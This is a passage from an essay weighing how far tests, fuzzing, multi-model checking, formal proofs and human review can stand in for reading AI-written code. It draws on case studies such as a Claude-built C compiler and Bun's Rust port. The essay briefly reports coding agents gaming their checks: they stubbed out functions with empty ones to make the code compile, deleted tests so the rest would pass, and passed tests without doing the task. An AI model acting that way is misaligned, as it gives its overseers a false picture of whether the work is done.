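2. Automatic rules apply to every change, for example that no password may appear in the code, or that all payments code must use the same type for amounts of money.
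3. People write down what counts as success before an agent starts.
4. Each agent can touch only the files its task needs, and some changes always go to a human reviewer. These include changes to login code or the structure of the database, and any new outside library.
5. A second agent checks the work of the first, and a third may try to break it.

Jain approvingly quotes StrongDM's rule against human review, but his fourth layer keeps human review for the changes he considers most dangerous. The report feature would probably not have triggered that review, because it used the existing login code and didn't alter the database or add a library. Jain criticizes AI code review because a second agent has "the same blind spots" as the first. His fifth layer may have the same problem, even though it gives the second agent a more hostile task.

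Engineered Intelligence puts more weight on what a program reveals while it runs. It compares two versions of an automated review on the same change of 83 files. The first focused on code style and the original request, and none of its nine findings concerned what the program would log. The second began by checking whether anyone could tell afterwards what the code had done. It found that five database calls left no trace in the logs, and that the program logged a message as sent after the messaging service had rejected it. Such faults slow containment because investigators start with missing or false information. The review also flags any deleted or weakened test and checks for a specification change that justifies it, since agents sometimes delete a test to make the rest pass.

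Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, is the most careful of these writers about where the method works. He maintains ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks typed computer commands into their parts, and he rarely reviews its code. Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations, uses ShellSyntaxTree's output to decide whether it may run a command or must ask its user first. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never approved.

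Stannard gives three reasons for trusting the program anyway. First, it has one narrow job, which doesn't include judging whether a command is safe, and when a command is too complicated to analyse, it refuses and warns Netclaw. Second, it is quick to check. His team collected thousands of commands that models had actually issued, recorded how the program should read each one, and can now test it against the whole collection in under a minute. Third, he owns Netclaw, so he learns of mistakes within a day or two and adds each one to the collection.

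These are good reasons, but the feedback is uneven, because users will complain about having to approve the same harmless command ten times and may never notice when an assistant wrongly runs a command. Stannard looks for both kinds of mistake, but the original commands came from assistants doing ordinary work, and an attacker would try commands that no assistant has ever needed.

Stannard says people should read most AI-written code, and he considers his own project a rare exception. Applications for end users take a lot of work to check because they hold personal data and passwords and connect to many other systems.

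### A compiler and a port

Two much larger projects have published more than StrongDM did. In both, agents wrote nearly all the code and tests did most of the checking.

| | C compiler | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100,000 lines | About 1 million added lines, replacing 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
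| Tests passed | 99% in most compiler test suites | 100% on six platforms |
| Known faults | Several missing or buggy parts | 19 regressions, all since fixed |

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment Carlini ran at Anthropic in early 2026. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without internet access. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. It can also build other well-known programs, such as the database PostgreSQL.

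Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, because he found that agents would solve the wrong problem unless the checks were nearly perfect. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they got stuck because they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a test oracle, compiling most of the kernel's files with it and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled those files correctly. If it didn't, he could narrow down the faulty files by recompiling some of them with GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

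The compiler still has serious gaps. It can't produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that step. Its own tools for the last stages of building a program are buggy. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke working features, and Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations without full success. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, later reviewed the code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

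Carlini was uneasy about his own result. He used to break into companies' products for a living to find their weaknesses, and he calls it "a real concern" that programmers might deploy software they have never personally verified. He warns that when agents work alone, people are tempted to assume the work is finished because the tests pass, though it seldom is. His compiler passes 99% of most test suites but isn't yet a full replacement for GCC.

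Bun is a more demanding case because people depend on it. It runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), its creator explains that the old version, written in the language Zig, kept crashing and leaking memory because of mistakes that Rust's compiler can often catch. Sumner isn't neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

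Sumner didn't ask for a redesign. He and the model first wrote a guide for turning each Zig pattern into Rust, and tried it on three files. Up to 64 agents then translated all 1,448 files. For each piece, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied corrections. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests. They sometimes cheated here too. When Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones, and he had to change their instructions.

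Bun's existing test suite is written in TypeScript, so it could check the new version the same way it had checked the old one. On one Linux system, it made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running.

The port still introduced at least 19 regressions, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version did some necessary work inside an assertion, a check that programmers put in code to catch mistakes. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of release builds, the versions shipped to users, so those builds skipped the work. This broke a feature that updates a web page while its developer edits it, though only for some projects. In another case, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from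 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some projects exceeded.

Nineteen regressions in a million lines isn't many, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But the count includes only faults that somebody has found, and checks after the merge kept finding more problems. The team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and "addressed the findings", but didn't publish their number or severity. It also set up fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which humans review. The commentary *Rust on My Bun* quotes a complaint that the merged code failed even the most basic checks by Miri, a tool that finds invalid memory use in Rust. Sumner says Miri now runs on a growing part of the code.

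Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026. According to Sumner, barely anyone noticed. Willison confirmed in July that this version appeared to be running on millions of devices, although Bun had so far released it only on its early-access channel.

This success is weaker evidence about unread code than it appears from the numbers. Sumner read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, and the port kept the old structure, so anyone who understood the Zig version could follow the Rust one. Bun's team still held the program theory. The project is strong evidence that tests can support a huge change that nobody could read in full, but it doesn't show what happens when a team lacks that theory.

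### Which ordinary software is like this?

All three projects with named checks already had a way to determine the right answer. Carlini had GCC, Sumner had Bun's tests, and Stannard had thousands of commands with the correct readings. The tasks also had clear boundaries, and wrong answers usually showed up within minutes or days. Mistakes were mostly easy to undo. Nobody depended on Carlini's compiler, Bun's users could stay on the old version, and ShellSyntaxTree has the option of returning no answer.

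The closest match in an ordinary business is a rewrite. If the invoice shop moves its billing code to another language, it can run the old and new versions on last year's orders and compare every total to the cent. Tax calculations and file conversions can often be checked in a similar way, because official examples, old records or another program can supply the right answers. For work like this, premise 3 looks much too pessimistic.

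Copying an old program's behavior also copies its mistakes. Bun's port copied a counting error from the Zig version, and the error became reachable only because of the lowered limit on file names. If the shop's old program let Bert open Anna's invoices, a faithful new one would too, and the comparison would show no difference.

New features are harder to test because there is no old version to compare them with. StrongDM's scenarios are an attempt to provide another way to judge whether the code behaves correctly. This method is the closest to what an ordinary company would need, so it is especially unfortunate that StrongDM has not reported its results, leaving the method with the least published evidence.

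The Hacker News commenters argued over a small example. An agent wrote code to delete one entry from a table, and the code searched the whole table instead of using the fast method available. It passed its tests. One side said that a team that cares about speed should test for speed and needn't look at the code. The other side asked how anyone would know to state that requirement without having seen the code. The first side is right that a time limit would work, and a team can set one without knowing how the table works. But nobody can write a separate test for every combination of operations, and one commenter pointed out that two operations can each meet their limit and still be too slow when a user runs one straight after the other.

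The method is also poorly suited to checking who can access private data. A leak doesn't make anything crash, so the shop may learn of it months later or never. The shop can restore last week's code in a minute, but that doesn't undo the leak if a stranger has already seen Anna's invoice. Twins and phased releases help with faults that people notice during the trial, but much less with faults that only an attacker would look for.

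A team can still make part of this work easier to check. Stannard suggests starting with modest programs, such as one that confirms that every link in an application works for logged-in users. The shop could have a program log in as Bert after every change and request each of Anna's records from every page that serves them. That check would have caught both the invoice flaw and the report flaw without anyone reading the code. But somebody would first have to specify which records are private and which of Anna's colleagues are allowed to see them.

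## What passing tests can and cannot establish

According to premise 3, tests don't close the gap that unread code leaves. How far that is true depends on how much a passed test proves. The best-known answer is Dijkstra's, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, considered a circuit in his university's new computer that multiplied two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 million billion. Each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a tiny sample, which might miss whole classes of difficult cases. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box.

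Testing can show the absence of bugs when the problem is small. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, if a function has few possible inputs, someone can test them all. If the invoice shop has four kinds of user, five kinds of record and three things a user can do with a record, there are 60 combinations, and a test can cover every one. But most programs have far too many inputs to test them all, so testers have to draw conclusions from a sample.

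### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives. One request succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean runs wants to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to take the value of p at which a clean streak of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

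(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most 0.1% of requests. For a service that gets a million requests a day, that still allows 1,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tester can't know that from these runs. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester needs three million clean runs. At 5,000 runs an hour, that takes 25 days, which many companies could manage.

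The rule holds only if the test runs resemble real use and each result is checked reliably. The runs must also be independent, so a thousand small variations on one order don't count as a thousand independent runs.

Test results are also weaker evidence if the tests shaped the program. If an agent edits its code until 3,000 tests pass, it was bound to pass them eventually, so the result is much weaker evidence that the program will handle the next request correctly. Held-out scenarios reduce this problem, but it slowly returns if a team keeps revising the code until those scenarios pass too. Models also sometimes pass a test without doing the task it was meant to check.

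Every change to a program raises the question of its reliability again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that most statistical models of debugging assume that every repair works. But a repair can add a fault worse than the one it removed, and the only way they see to gain confidence in it is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. A team whose agents merge dozens of changes a day never runs one version for that long. It can run a fresh sample of tests on each version, but the amount of testing then grows with the number of versions.

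### When failures have to be extremely rare

The standard for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure left out software faults and isn't an extravagant demand. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this standard takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Using more machines doesn't help enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

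Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't solve the problem either, because the bugs that cause failures most often turn up first. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the program's average time to failure at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

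If a program runs all the time on a million machines, a fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of running would appear about 200 times a year, and somebody would probably report it. The invoice shop's own code runs on one or two servers, so such a fault could go unnoticed for as long as the shop exists.

Most companies don't need a standard nearly as strict as aviation's, and for some of their software, testing can check even very demanding standards. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see the first failure after 16 days, even at the failure rate in their flight example. Such a program runs so rarely that it can meet the same standard with a much higher failure rate per run. A monthly billing job is somewhat like this, if the company can tell whether each bill is right. Premise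 3 is therefore weak for accidental failures in ordinary business software.

### An attacker chooses the input

These calculations all assume that test inputs arrive in about the same mix as real ones, but an attacker can send any input. Customers normally follow links to their own spending reports, so a million recorded requests could easily include none in which Bert asks for Anna's. If all of them succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three in a million, even though the program fails every time Bert changes the number in the address.

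Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another. An attacker deliberately changes the environment. Security depends on whether a harmful input exists and how much work it takes to find one. The failure rate in ordinary use is very weak evidence of either, because an attacker might need only an afternoon to find a fault that would appear once in 5,000 years of such use.

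Testers can also choose hostile inputs, which may let them find a flaw before attackers do. They then lose the statistical guarantee, because nobody knows what mix of inputs attackers will use. Two techniques make the search for flaws much more productive than writing tests one at a time.

One is fuzzing, which Bun's team used to test its port with unusual inputs. Suppose the shop's program for reading uploaded files crashes only if a file starts with four particular bytes. A random file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. But many fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches. If the program checks the bytes one by one, a file with the right first byte gets further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies the next byte. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so about a thousand attempts can be enough if each one varies the right byte.

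This works less well if the program checks all four bytes at once, because a partly correct guess then gives the same result as a wrong one. A bigger problem is that a basic fuzzer detects only failures that are obvious without knowing what the program is for, such as crashes, endless loops and invalid memory use. Detecting these was useful for Bun, but a basic fuzzer would miss the shop sending Bert a stranger's report, because nothing crashes when that happens.

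Property-based testing adds a better test oracle. A person or a model states something that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that violates it. For the shop's refunds, the property might be that customers never get back more than they paid. The tool makes up orders, discounts and returns, and checks the total after each one.

Suppose the shop sells three items as a bundle for 20 euros and refunds a third of the price for each item returned. A third of 20 euros rounds to 6.67, so a customer who returns the items one at a time gets 20.01. Few people would think to test that, but a tool that generates thousands of orders will probably find it. Many of these tools then look for the simplest failure, which here might be a two-cent bundle with a total refund of three cents. The fault can be found without anyone reading the refund code, and a programmer who did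 read it could easily miss the rounding.

Property-based tests still examine only a sample of inputs, and the tool generates only the kinds of case that its settings describe. If every generated order belongs to the same customer, no test will show that one customer can claim another's refund. Someone must also think of the property to test, because the technique supplies many strange inputs but gives little help in deciding what the shop would consider wrong.

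### When the code and the tests share a mistake

A model can write the properties and tests too, and many teams let it. Suppose the shop's specification says customers may return goods within 30 days. The owner means 30 days from delivery, but the model counts from the day of the order. It writes a test that expects the program to refuse a return 31 days after the order, and the test passes. The same check would pass on a million generated dates. The tests show that the code matches the model's reading of the rule, but they can't show that the reading is wrong.

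A different model can write the tests, but this remedy works only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Long before coding agents existed, engineers tried a similar approach called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides each result. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli use this example to show why it is tempting to assume independence.

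In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

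Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with the same task in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. The table also uses a figure from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) for the number of joint failures expected in the original experiment if the students' programs had failed independently.

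| Results on a million inputs | 27 students' programs | 48 agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

In both experiments, the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. On two inputs, eight of the students' programs failed at once. The worst program in each experiment passed the first 200 tests but failed on about 1% of inputs. This fits the rule of three, by which 200 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

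A bad specification alone doesn't explain the students' shared mistakes, because an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities. Several students made the same errors in geometry. More than one, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders as seen from a given point. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, but according to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

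Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on about one input in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were spread randomly over all inputs.

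Many of the agents' programs also made the same mistake when checking one condition, whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous. Changing the programming language or the tool didn't reliably help. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

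Voting still helped somewhat. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs and found that the majority was wrong on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. But one program accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Checking one model's code against another's works well for catching an occasional mistake by one model, but much less well for catching a mistake that several models tend to make.

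Studies outside programming have found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will be less useful for catching each other's.

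More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. These figures don't carry over directly to code, because a multiple-choice test shows every model the same tempting wrong answer, while a specification has no list of options. None of the studies had one model write tests for another's program, so they are only indirect evidence of how well that would work.

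The Colombian result also shows that disagreement between models can be useful even if a vote isn't. Engineers have treated disagreement between programs as a warning for decades. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if they disagreed. The shop could similarly hold back a refund and ask a person to decide if two programs calculate different amounts. With the 30-day rule, a person would be asked if even one model counted from delivery and the rest from the order date. If all of them counted from the order date, the programs would agree and nobody would be asked.

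### What a proof adds

Formal verification is the strongest reply to Dijkstra's remark, and the one he preferred. If a machine-checked proof shows that refunds for an order never exceed the payment, that holds for every order the specification covers, including any that an attacker might invent, and not just for a tested sample. The proof would fail until somebody corrected the rounding fault in the program.

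The traditional objection to proving programs correct is that it takes too much work. Dijkstra's notes include a proof, about a page long, that a two-line search loop does what it should, and he admits that its length infuriates him. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Others have since verified much more than toy programs. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, mentions complete operating system kernels, but he too says that full verification is often too expensive.

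Coding agents might change this, because writing a proof is hard but checking one is mechanical. A model can try a thousand wrong proofs and the checker will reject them all, so the team doesn't need to trust the model or read the proof. The team still has to trust the checker, which may have faults, but the same checker can serve thousands of projects and so gets far more scrutiny than any one company's code. The model and the checker can also run unattended, which removes much of the tedium that Dijkstra complained about.

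Even if proofs took less work, not every program would be provable. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. The software for an online shop is a poor candidate if it has grown through hundreds of agent-written changes and calls outside payment and delivery services. A small, separate piece that calculates refunds or decides who may see a record is a much better one. Developers could prove such pieces correct and test the rest, which might cover a large part of what the shop's owners most fear. But they would also have to make sure that the rest of the program uses the proven pieces, because even a perfect permission check can't protect a page that never calls it.

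A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. A program that never refunds anybody satisfies "Refunds never exceed the payment." To rule that out, someone has to add that customers who return everything get a full refund. An agent could also prove that its code applies the 30-day rule as specified, even though the specification counts from the wrong day. If a model translated the owner's sentence into formal notation, the shared mistake would now be in the specification, and the proof might make people less inclined to look for it.

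Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. A proof that the shop's payment service never charges twice might assume that each clock reading is later than the one before. The proof would be valid, but Anna would still pay 160 euros after the clock jumped back. Similarly, a proof that a login page accepts only correct passwords would normally not cover whether its response time reveals which usernames exist.

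So somebody still has to judge the specification and its assumptions. That can be much less work than reading the code. The refund rule takes two sentences, while the program that applies it may run to hundreds of lines. But fewer programmers can read formal notation than Python, and the people who know the business best often can't read either. A team can partly get around this by asking them about concrete cases. The shop's owner doesn't need to read a formula to say whether a customer can return shoes that arrived three weeks after the order. If the owner would accept a return that isn't allowed under the specification, either the owner or the specification is wrong.

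A person who can answer such questions well knows much of what Naur meant by the theory of a program, at least the part that links the program to the business. Verification therefore weakens the case for reading code more than the case for understanding the program. A company could be quite safe with proven code that no human has read, as long as someone understands what has been proven and what assumptions the proof depends on.

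### Reading has no guarantee either

To be fair, these standards should apply to human review as well as to tests and proofs. When a reviewer approves a change, nobody can calculate a 95% confidence limit on its failure rate. The approval also looks the same whether the reviewer read every line closely or was distracted.

One could at least judge the reviewer by past results, and Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a method has succeeded in all of n similar cases, and there is no other reason to trust or distrust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 good approvals, the chance is 99%. The formula works just as well for an agent, which can build a record much faster than a person. But it assumes that the next change is like the earlier ones, and that someone would have noticed if an earlier one had gone wrong. With security flaws, the second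 assumption is doubtful for people and agents alike, because approving a change with an undiscovered flaw counts as a success.

Reading code might still contribute something that tests can't. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To conclude after such a short test that it has an even chance of running for a million hours, someone essentially has to have believed that before the test. That belief needs a good reason, such as a simple design or a long record with very similar products. Someone who understands how the program works may have such a reason, or may see that the million-hour claim is absurd. Owners who don't understand the program have to find a reason elsewhere. In either case, Littlewood and Strigini find that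 even several kinds of good evidence together justify only somewhat more confidence than one kind alone.

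## What human reading catches, and whether models can read instead

When people read a colleague's change before it merges, they may find a defect, and they also learn how that part of the program works. A team that stops reading code loses both benefits. Tests, proofs and machine review are mainly meant to replace the search for defects.

The value of that first benefit depends on how many defects people find. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, considers security-focused code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. Measured results are much more mixed and depend heavily on how people read the code.

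### Fagan's inspections

The best results come from formal inspection, which few teams use today. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM did it. A typical team had four people: the program's designer, programmer and tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project. Each first studied the material alone, using lists of the errors found most often in recent inspections. In the meeting, one of them explained the program in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the others looked for errors. They left repairs until after the meeting, and the moderator later checked that they had been made.

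The insurer Aetna tried the method in 1975 on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later tests found another 8, and none appeared in the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. Fagan cautions that IBM's results don't represent every situation. The Aetna figure covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it is weak evidence of how well inspections catch flaws that only an attacker would look for.

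About half of the errors the inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. This partly answers the objection that readers can't notice what is missing. Fagan's inspectors could see gaps because they had the higher-level design documents to compare the program with and the designer in the room. One of their checklists also begins with a section on what might be missing. Someone who reads an agent's pull request alone, with a one-sentence specification, has much less to compare it with.

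In a later experiment with programs that were already fairly reliable, participants found more errors with Fagan's method than with either of two alternatives, but no method found more than half of the known errors.

Inspections are also slow. Fagan's figures for business software imply that a team of four needs about 13 person-hours to prepare for and inspect 1,000 statements of code. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees mentioned 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week, which would take three to seven people working full time to inspect.

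### What everyday review finds

Hardly anyone adopted the full method. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, Beck recalls that it was too much work, so teams settled for asking a colleague to look at a change before it merged. Even that often became a formality, and Beck admits approving changes he didn't have time to understand.

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 reviewers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept people aware of each other's work, and led to better solutions. Other researchers classified over 750 defects from different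 reviews and found that 75% didn't affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing those made the code easier to understand and change.

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, argue that reviews at Microsoft often miss faults that should have blocked a change. They note that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* replies that this figure doesn't measure how many defects reviewers catch. If a change has three defects and a reviewer identifies each in a separate comment but also leaves 17 other comments, the reviewer has found every defect, even though only 15% of the comments are about defects.

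Counts of security problems have the same weakness. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes identified among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. Reviewers clearly do discuss real vulnerabilities, but nobody can calculate what share they catch without knowing how many vulnerabilities they approved.

### Planted vulnerabilities

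To measure how often reviewers catch flaws, researchers have to plant the flaws themselves. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional experience. The instructions didn't mention security. One version of the code allowed SQL injection, and 52 of its 80 reviewers (65%) noticed. The other version failed to reject a negative number, which a user could exploit, and 14 of its 66 reviewers (21%) noticed.

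The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. On a second reading, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the other flaw. People are much better at spotting flaws they know from textbooks, as PentesterLab says models are.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether telling reviewers to look for security problems helps them find more. The 150 participants reviewed code with two flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak method of encryption. Without special instructions, 3% of reviewers found one flaw and 21% found the other. Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the rates to about 46% and 62%. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

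A one-sentence instruction therefore helped more than a checklist, and it takes almost no effort to add. Engineered Intelligence's automated review likewise missed the logging faults until its instructions included a check for them.

Reviewers also struggle with complete programs. In an experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

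The two experiments by Braz's group tested people on code they had never seen. For the 2021 study, the researchers avoided code from any existing project so that nobody would have an advantage. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the reviewer who knows the shop and asks why Bert can open Anna's report. The results show that people who lacked the program theory did not read the code very well. A team that has already lost the theory would probably get less protection than it expects from having somebody read every change.

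### Heartbleed and xz

Serious flaws can go unnoticed for years even in code that anyone can read. Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. A second developer reviewed the change before it was merged, but the flaw remained in published versions for two years. In 2014, a Google engineer found it while reading the code line by line, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently while working on its testing tools.

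Both sides can cite this case, because one reader missed the flaw, while another reader and a team that relied on testing each found it. It mattered more that someone was examining that part of the program closely, with security in mind, than whether they did it by reading.

Someone spent about two years earning the trust of the project behind xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, and then hid a backdoor in it. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged releases, so even a careful reader of the public repository would not have seen all of it.

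Freund's discovery supports the case for monitoring software instead of reading it, because it began with the behavior of a running system. But an automatic check would have needed a rule against logins slowing by half a second, and most people would have ignored the delay. Freund knew enough about the system to find the delay odd and trace its source, which is closer to having a program theory than to reviewing changes.

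### What happens when the volume rises

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The company roughly reached that goal ten months later. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

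| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because the total tripled while the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

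The company didn't revert a larger share of its changes, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If human review had been stopping many serious defects, one might expect quality to have fallen.

This is some evidence that the lost reviews weren't catching much. But automated review was expanding at the same time and may have caught the same defects. Reverts are also a poor measure of security, because nobody reverts a change over an undiscovered flaw. The results from He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

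Osmani cites much worse figures from Faros AI, a vendor in this market, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges without any review rose by 31%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. The figures don't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents, because these teams were also producing more code and writing it differently.

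Even when people do read the code, they may overestimate how well they understand it. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that writing code by hand checks a programmer's understanding, because someone who doesn't understand a program usually can't change it successfully. Someone who reviews an agent's change after it has passed the tests doesn't have that check and must judge their own understanding. In experiments on what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did.

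Spinellis thinks fluent code makes this worse. When a person makes a mistake out of tiredness or a wrong assumption, a colleague who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing it. A model produces whatever is most plausible, so even its faulty code tends to look right. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which makes them less likely to notice what the system left out.

This argument comes from general psychology and has no data on code review. It also overstates the built-in check, since people often get code to work by trial and error. The reviewers He and colleagues studied don't seem to have trusted AI too readily. After controlling for author, month and size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received around 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. But reviewers can comment on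 a change without understanding it. A team could test for the illusion by asking reviewers to explain a change from memory before they approve it.

Whoever submits the code could take back some of this burden. Willison (2025) says in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* that developers should try each change by hand, show the results, and add an automated test that fails without the change. That would spare reviewers a lot of broken code, but it might not have exposed the flaw in the spending reports.

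### Models as reviewers

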